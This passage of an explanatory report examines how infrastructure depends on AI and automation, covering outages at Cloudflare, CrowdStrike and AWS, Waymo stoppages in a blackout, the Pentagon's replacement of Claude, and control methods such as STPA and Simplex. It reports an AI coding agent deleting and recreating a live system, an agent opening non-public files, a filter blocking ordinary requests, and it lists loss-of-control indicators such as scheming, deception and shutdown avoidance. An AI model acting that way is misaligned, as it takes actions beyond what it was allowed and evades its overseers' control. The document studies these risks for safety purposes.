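Cloudflare's engineers were updating the database in stages, so the query that ran every five minutes produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database answered it. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence. These symptoms led the team to suspect a large attack.

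They first worked on a storage service whose errors turned out to be a symptom of the problem. At 13:05 they routed that service and a login service around the failing software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had sent an older file across the network, and most traffic was flowing again. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

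The main repair came 190 minutes after the first errors, and the engineers spent 137 of those minutes finding the cause. An off switch for the bot filter would have saved time only once somebody knew to use it. Cloudflare's customers had even less control, since most could not log in to change their settings. The login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was also down.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and both versions failed. The new version returned errors. The old one kept traffic moving but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also blocked people. This failure was less obvious than an error page because the false scores could be mistaken for a real wave of bots. Neither version rejected the bad file and kept using the last good one, as a cautious engineer might want a dosing controller to do in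 the same position.

The systems that failed in this outage depended on an AI model, but the model did not cause the failure. It made no errors before the file broke it, and a bot filter with handwritten rules could have crashed the same way if it had loaded a similar file. But Cloudflare made the file for the model, which is also why it sent the file to every machine within minutes. Cloudflare said it would start checking its own files as strictly as files from users and add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network.

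### CrowdStrike and the repair of millions of computers

Rapid distribution also explains the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which AI did not cause. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. That day it sent customers a small file of detection rules, one of which used a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

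Staff saw a blue error screen, which usually came back when they restarted the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

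This was a common-mode failure on a very large scale. Organisations with nothing else in common failed within the same hour or so, and a spare computer was no help if it ran the same software. The repair took far longer than Cloudflare's, because Cloudflare could fix its whole network centrally. A vendor that updates models in thousands of pump controllers could face either kind of repair, depending largely on whether the controllers can still receive a correction after a bad update.

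### Waymo's stoppages in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and usually proceed on their own, but at some difficult junctions a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going.

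Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some signals were out from noon, but the cars had few problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and remote workers took longer to answer them. Some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

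A queue like this can build up quickly. As an invented example, suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 50, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes, even though the cars drive as well as before. In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, even if all 70 work at once.

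*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account. The first fire crew at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. got stuck behind another Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. A third car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, even though the city had sent Waymo messages to avoid the area.

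Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Waymo suspended new rides, but that did not clear cars already in the road, and reports of trouble peaked afterward, between 6 and 8 p.m.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's staff said the suspension came late because they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

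Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars entered the area affected by the power outage and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in most of the others, staff or a tow truck collected the car. Some stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, so the total does not measure how often cars were waiting for a remote worker. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

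Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The power cut started the problem, and the cars' need for confirmation turned it into a stoppage. Asking a person when unsure is a sensible rule for one car, but hundreds of cars had the same reason to be unsure that evening, so demand for approval was highest when the city most needed to avoid delays. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote help depends on them. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that the stoppages showed a need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over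 Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests. It has also reduced its use of the overloaded human check by adding a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the original confirmation rule as a precaution from early deployment that the company was adjusting to suit its present size. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

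That may be the right choice if the cars can handle junctions well on their own when the traffic lights are out. As evidence, Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But it has not published how many of those crossings a person confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how safely the cars would have crossed without help.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in San Francisco. This is the company's own figure, and outside checks on its record are only partly independent. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles in a study co-written with Waymo staff. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. This measure is useful because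 Waymo can't choose which claims other people make, but two injury claims are a small number for estimating a rate.

Government checks have been less favourable. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a good comparison of deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only one or two in the roughly 127 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by September 2025.

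Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on most days and still do harm in an emergency by stopping together and delaying an ambulance. The safety benefit may well outweigh that harm, but crash rates can't show whether it does, because they don't include such delays. Human drivers were also stuck in gridlock that night, and the city acknowledged that it could not easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

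### The disputed AWS interruption

Nobody blamed the AI for the Cloudflare outage, but accounts differ on whether AI was to blame for an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers used was down for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that such tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody else had to approve the changes.

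Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying any tool or manual action could cause the same problem. Afterwards, it required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

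The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent may have chosen a destructive repair and wrong permissions may have allowed it. Amazon did not deny in its published reply that Kiro deleted the environment. A person could have made the same mistake, as Amazon argued, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete a working environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish any counts.

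Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools had played a part in a second outage. Amazon's post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, the company said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. Other outlets, such as The Standard, repeat the Financial Times' claims and so don't confirm them.

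Two months earlier, in October 2025, ordinary automation had caused a far more damaging AWS outage. It lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, the payment service Venmo and many others, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

At AWS, the company had given the agent its access. An OpenAI agent that reportedly opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came from outside. The staff of such a portal didn't install the agent, so they can't change its settings and may not know it is there. Their main defence is the same access control that keeps out human intruders. They can block the agent without disrupting the service, because the service doesn't depend on it. Removing an embedded component, which already has permission to act, may stop the service.

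### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when operators don't know that an automatic function exists. Boeing had added software called MCAS but left it out of the pilots' manual. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if the wing seemed tilted too steeply into the airflow. It followed fixed rules rather than using AI, and it relied on one sensor at a time.

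On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. The pilots didn't know why the nose kept dropping, but they eventually switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and landed safely. A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. The captain countered the software more than 20 times, but nobody cut the motor's power, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

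Boeing and the American aviation regulator then told pilots about the switches. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight faced the same kind of fault and used the switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel meant to replace the motor. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash. Regulators around the world grounded the model. It returned to service in the United States after 20 months, with software that compares two sensors and can't keep repeating its command.

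The first crash is a warning to anyone who buys equipment containing a model the maker hasn't mentioned. The crew in the second crash knew about the automation and how to stop it, but their fallback didn't work in the conditions they faced.

### Accidents as failures of control

Waymo's cars worked as designed, and so did MCAS, given the false reading it received. Investigators often look for a part that broke, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for cases like these called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a loss of control, in which nothing kept the system within its safety limits. Perrow also thought parts could combine to cause an accident, but STAMP gives analysts a set procedure for finding out how.

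The analyst describes the system as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, sends commands to a process through actuators and receives feedback on the result through sensors. The controller chooses commands based on a process model, which for a person is their understanding of what the process is doing.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this picture to look for accidents before they happen. At the invented waterworks, it would have four steps:

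1. List the losses to prevent, such as illness in the town, and the hazards that lead to them, such as under-dosed water leaving the works.
2. Draw the control loops: the operator oversees the dosing model, the model sets the pump, and the analyser reports back.
3. Take each command, such as "switch to a fixed dose", and ask how it could be unsafe. The operator might fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it too early or too late, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
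4. Work out why each of these might happen. For example, the operator might switch too late because the display uses the same slimed probe as the model.

Part of the trouble in San Francisco was that Waymo suspended its service late, almost an hour after the requests had surged. Cloudflare kept sending out feature files for three hours after they began to cause crashes. In each incident below, people also misunderstood or only partly understood what was happening.

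| Incident | Role of AI | What people understood | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Dependency | An attack might be under way | Cloudflare's own database was producing oversized files |
| Waymo | Dependency | The power would return soon | Requests were arriving faster than staff could answer them |
| AWS, on Amazon's account | Disputed | The engineer had ordinary permissions | The permissions were broader than expected |
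| Lion Air, second flight | None | Something was pushing the nose down | MCAS was responding to a faulty sensor |

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to a person in charge of a system that contains AI. For each point in the loop, it lists ways the AI could make control fail, in a table that engineers can use as prompts.

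Several of their scenarios could happen with an ordinary model. The person may overestimate what the AI can do, or not notice that conditions now differ from its training data. The AI may act too fast for anyone to react, so the person has to predict what it will do. An organisation may relax its safety rules after a lucky period without incidents. People may also refuse to take the AI offline even when they recognise that they should. Barrett and colleagues attribute this refusal to lost revenue and disrupted services, which are part of the cost C in the earlier switch-off calculation. They also cite pressure from investors and managers' reluctance to admit that a project they backed has gone wrong.

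Other scenarios assume an AI with its own aims. Such an AI might behave well only during tests, or ignore a command by treating the sender as an impostor. The Cloudflare and Waymo reports contain no evidence of such behaviour.

Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. This is a modest test, since they wrote both the table and the example and did not compare the method with any other. They also left out systems in which AI advises the person in control, such as CAISO's outage reviewers, and those in which an AI controller stands between the person and the process, such as a model that sets a chlorine pump. STPA lists ways to fail but not how likely each one is, so it can't supply the probability p that an operator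 needs when deciding whether to switch off.

Leveson advises looking beyond the event that set off an accident to the slow decline that came before it, and Barrett and colleagues repeat this advice. Waymo's hotline had already shown signs of such a decline. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text. Regular tests of the hotline might have revealed the problem before the power cut.

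### What reaches the public

Published incident reports leave out many AI errors, including many that a person caught. Cloudflare had to explain its outage because a large part of the internet had noticed it, and passers-by filmed Waymo's cars. If a dosing model recommends a dangerous dose and the operator rejects it, the public will probably never hear about it. None of the incidents above involved an AI controlling a power grid or a waterworks, whose operators have strong reasons to keep faults private.

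Counts of failures also mean little without the number of times a failure could have happened. Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests its cars made that night, or how many long stops occur in the same area on a normal Saturday. As a rough comparison, the city had 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the day of the power cut and 6 one week earlier. It considers the 42 an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything.

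Companies usually investigate their own incidents. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld the number of stoppages at a regulatory conference on 9 January 2026. Waymo released the figure three weeks later, but the city still has no data on where each car stopped or for how long. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the city has records of at least four such incidents. Amazon has published only the conclusions of its internal report on its December interruption.

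Later accounts of an incident can add errors. KQED wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported over 1,500 stalled vehicles. Both apparently mistook Waymo's count of 1,593 stops for a count of cars. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

Aviation handles incident reporting better. Government investigators examined the wreckage and flight recorders of the Lion Air aircraft and published a long report, so engineers elsewhere can check their explanation of the crash. No comparable body has published an investigation of the Cloudflare or AWS incidents.

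### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to technology buyers, predicted in February 2026 that by 2028 misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country". The forecast covers AI in cyber-physical systems, which include operational technology, robots and drones. In Gartner's example, a badly configured model misclassifies ordinary demand on a power grid as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The announcement gives no probability or method. It also does not define a shutdown, so it is unclear whether a serious but local failure would count.

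None of the incidents described here would meet it. The Cloudflare incident had the closest mechanism, since a flawed change produced a bad file for a model, but that model was filtering web traffic. CrowdStrike's file stopped essential services in many countries, but no AI was at fault. The San Francisco incident involved AI in a physical system, but it affected only one city and began with a power cut.

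A single event could combine these features. Ordinary configuration and automation errors caused three very large outages between July 2024 and November 2025, and a model connected to live grid controls would be exposed to the same kind of error. But the model would also need the authority to disconnect customers. Gartner says modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but the grid operators in the field reports mostly use it to forecast and advise. It seems the forecast can come true only if operators hand over much more control within about two years, or if some have already done so without publishing it.

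Gartner mainly recommends a "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use. Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion about its own network, where turning off the bot filter would have let traffic through. In San Francisco, however, the cars had already stopped, and fire crews needed someone to move them.

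## What happens when AI or automation has to be removed

An override switch helps only if the organisation can cope with the hours or months after someone uses it. Government orders, disputes and attacks sometimes force organisations to give up systems they rely on, and these cases provide some of the little direct evidence of dependence. The effects depend heavily on whether the organisation can switch to a similar system from another supplier, as when a bank changes the vendor of its fraud model, or has to work without one.

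| Case | Notice | What took its place | Time taken | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense gives up Anthropic's Claude models, 2026 | Six months, later extended by about a month | Mostly other vendors' models | 220 days until the department said it had stopped | No published measurement |
| Anthropic suspends its Claude Fable 5 model, 2026 | None | Other Claude models remained available | 18 days until the government lifted its order | No published measurement |
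| Hackers disable remote control of parts of Ukraine's grid, 2015 | None | Staff working by hand | One to six hours to restore power | About 225,000 customers lost power |
| Ransomware attacks on US hospitals, 2016–2021 | None | Largely paper | About three weeks for patient numbers to recover | 17–25% fewer patients in the first week |

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude became the first language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The two sides then disagreed over the contract's terms, because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Before the break, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind"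 in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once and gave the Pentagon six months to do so (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The General Services Administration and the Department of Health and Human Services removed Claude within hours, according to an article reposted by Spiegelstuff (2026). Nearly three weeks later, other agencies were still reviewing how they used it. An agency can remove a chatbot quickly by closing accounts, but a quick removal doesn't show how its staff managed afterwards.

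The Pentagon's deadline moved twice. It would originally have been 27 August, six months after the announcement. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The order was slow to reach some contractors. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the restarted 180-day period. Some contractors had heard earlier, but the letter gave the rest about three weeks to find every use of Anthropic's products and another month to remove them.

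Even finding them was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends queries to Claude. A utility would have the same difficulty finding a "hidden" model in its payroll software.

The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. The Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists", provided the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes the memo as limiting exemptions to "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The reports on the phase-out don't give the number of exemption requests, which would be a useful measure of dependence because each request would identify a task for which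 a unit believed it had no substitute.

### What the users lost

Most of what is known about the effects of removing AI comes from interviews. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, found staff and contractors reluctant to switch. One contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the Pentagon had allowed.

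Some people delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, hoping the two sides would settle. Part of the phase-out's length therefore reflects reluctance and legal uncertainty rather than technical work.

Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, was the hardest known case. Its prompts and workflows relied on Anthropic's tools, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software as well as connect a different model. Accounts conflict on when Palantir finished. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90% of the whole transition was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD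 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But multiple sources told the BBC that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven, and some said the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir may have moved some functions long before others, or one side may be wrong.

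Michael said the change had "been great". He reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Both sides' accounts may be biased, since Michael was a senior official of the department that ordered the change and the anonymous critics had built their work around Claude. Neither side published a comparison of the same tasks before and after the change.

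Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. Putting Claude on the same portal would have left those limits in place, so the time difference doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude.

In the Air Force Times report, an official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in programs such as Excel. The work was slower, and the official called the whole shift wasteful. Analysts in 2026 had mostly learned their jobs before they had Claude, so they had had little time to lose the skills to work by hand. An analyst trained entirely with AI might find it much harder to fall back on Excel.

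Elsewhere the Pentagon replaced one vendor with several. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several vendors makes the next forced replacement easier, but it doesn't reduce dependence on AI in general, which may even grow at the same time. One official at the September conference had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

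### The court rulings and the position in November

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

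The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate the design or operation of a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under this law, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The replacement vendors also decide in training what their models will refuse to do.

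On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the Pentagon said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). When CNBC asked on 20 November whether the department was using Claude at all, Michael gave a narrower answer that left room for some other use: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

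Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar it from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Because a later ruling could reverse the ban, contractors have reason to keep the old connections and not spend much on new ones.

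### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government applied export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone, without notice. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

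Published accounts describe users' complaints and jokes when the model returned, but not what those users did in the meantime. The suspension didn't cover Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, and many people probably went back to whatever they had used the week before. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model within a few days of its release, so the episode is weak evidence about dependence. It is better evidence about the effects of short notice. If a waterworks had been sending its river readings to Fable 5 to calculate a chlorine dose, an order unrelated to water would have forced it to find another way to set the dose that same night.

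The restored service was also different, because Anthropic had added a stricter filter that blocks more cybersecurity requests, passes them to Opus 4.8 and sometimes blocks ordinary programming requests by mistake. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified this (IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*). An operator who gets a suspended model back would need to retest it before relying on it for the same job.

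A planned retirement is much less disruptive. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, during which a customer can send the same questions to the old and new models, compare the answers and fix the connections. The customer chooses when to switch and can postpone until the notice runs out if the new model does badly, but gets no practice working without a model.

### Restoring a grid by hand

Two older kinds of emergency, neither involving AI, are closer to a full removal of automation. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers, damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls. Operators could no longer close the breakers from the control room.

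Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016), in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, credit the switch to manual operation with restoring service within hours. But Zetter (2016) reported in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* that the distributors' control centres were still not fully working more than two months later, and that workers still had to operate breakers manually.

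The fallback worked because the breakers had manual controls, enough people knew how to use them, and the hackers had left the heavy equipment intact. The task was also fairly simple, because the crews were reconnecting customers to a national grid that was still running and didn't have to balance it themselves. A company that relied on AI to forecast solar output and dispatch thousands of batteries couldn't replace the AI by sending out crews to operate equipment by hand. It would need a simpler way of running the network, probably with more power stations on standby, and staff who had practised using it.

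### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals lose their computer systems often enough for researchers to study the effects. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals hit by ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays, with hospitals that weren't. It found that patient numbers dropped at the attacked hospitals, and that patients already there when an attack began were more likely to die there. It estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

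Every hospital can fall back on paper when its electronic records are unavailable. For *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 safety reports from one American hospital group and found 76 connected with computer downtime. Nearly half of the 76 involved laboratory tests, with problems such as mislabeled samples or late results. In 46% of the 76, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or didn't have one. Busy staff report only some of these problems, so the small total doesn't show that they are rare.

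Restoring computer systems can take months even when the data survive. Criminals attacked Ireland's public health service in May 2021 and handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems.

These figures show the effects of losing records, test results and messages together, which is far worse than losing a model that marks suspicious spots on a scan. They would be a closer guide to the effects of removing an AI system that a hospital had let take over ordering tests and passing on the results. The Irish case also suggests how long a fallback may have to last.

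### Plans, warning signs and exercises

Most planning for AI emergencies is about containing the AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) consider cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no agreed list of warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers write escalation procedures, train with them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that governments consider requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers.

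Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They address their main recommendations to governments and AI developers. A utility would need a separate plan to keep its own service running, because a developer that shuts down a dangerous model also takes it away from every customer who depends on it.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a set of warning signs for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats, and list seven indicators:

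- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended
- drifting away from the intended behaviour over time

Warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Level 1 means that the indicators have appeared only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared, in evidence ranging from controlled experiments to real deployments. By their own definitions, this would put the world above level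 1.

The scale measures how AI systems behave, not whether people could manage without them. An accurate dosing model with no sign of scheming would stay at level 0 for years, even as the waterworks lost its last manual operator. A utility could also track the number of staff who have dosed by hand in the past year, the date of the last test of the old controller, and how long the works ran without the model.

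The institute also held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, and concluded that people poorly understood the consequences of losing control of an AI. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they don't test whether the old controller still starts. Crews have practised under more realistic conditions, though not with AI. In November 2018, the US military's research agency DARPA had utility workers restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of attackers interfered.

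No operator of critical infrastructure appears to have published a test in which it switched off its AI and measured the result. The closest example is probably the colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which measured how often doctors found polyps before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Utilities may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't learn from them.

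A waterworks could safely practise dosing chlorine without its AI model on a weekday with a full reservoir. Staff would disconnect the model from the pump but leave it calculating, so that they could compare its doses with their own and reconnect it if the water went out of range. They would record how long they took to reach a steady dose, how much the chlorine at the tap varied and how many people they needed. The cost of those hours would replace the guessed cost of switching off in the earlier decision model. A second exercise with a rival vendor's model would measure the cost of replacement, and comparing the two costs would show how much the works' safety depends on another vendor always being available.

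## Engineering methods that keep an AI controller within limits

A plant can use a controller that nobody fully understands if simpler equipment limits the harm that controller can do. Engineers worked this way long before machine learning, because operators and ordinary controllers also make mistakes. Their main methods are independent safety trips, fixed limits on commands, and runtime assurance, which switches the plant to a proven controller before it crosses a limit.

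### Trips and command limits

A safety trip is a separate device that forces equipment into a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On a water tank, it could be a float switch with its own wire to the inlet valve. When the water lifts the float, the valve closes, whatever command the AI is sending. The trip needs its own sensor, because a trip that used the AI's level gauge would fail whenever the gauge did.

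Separate devices can still fail at the same time. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and its independent high-level switch didn't work either. A failed switch of this kind has no effect during normal operation, so staff discover the fault only by testing it.

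A command limit restricts what the AI can order in the first place. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learned controller for a hotel's cooling valves. Every five minutes it proposes an opening between 0 and 100%, and fixed code then calculates the command that the valve would receive:

new command = last command + (proposal − last command, cut to at most 10 points either way).

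Opening a valve from 20% to 100% takes at least eight cycles, or 40 minutes, which gives someone time to notice. Training cannot alter the code.

Such limits can reduce performance, as they did in RAND's simulated grid. A limit on individual commands also can't prevent harm from a series of permitted commands. For example, an AI could cause a tank to overflow by leaving an inlet valve half open for an hour, without breaking any rule about valve movements.

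### Runtime assurance and the tank

Runtime assurance checks the state of the plant as well as the commands. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers and update them while a system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a learned model, runs the plant without a safety guarantee. A simple safe controller can bring the plant out of danger. A monitor selects which one controls the plant.

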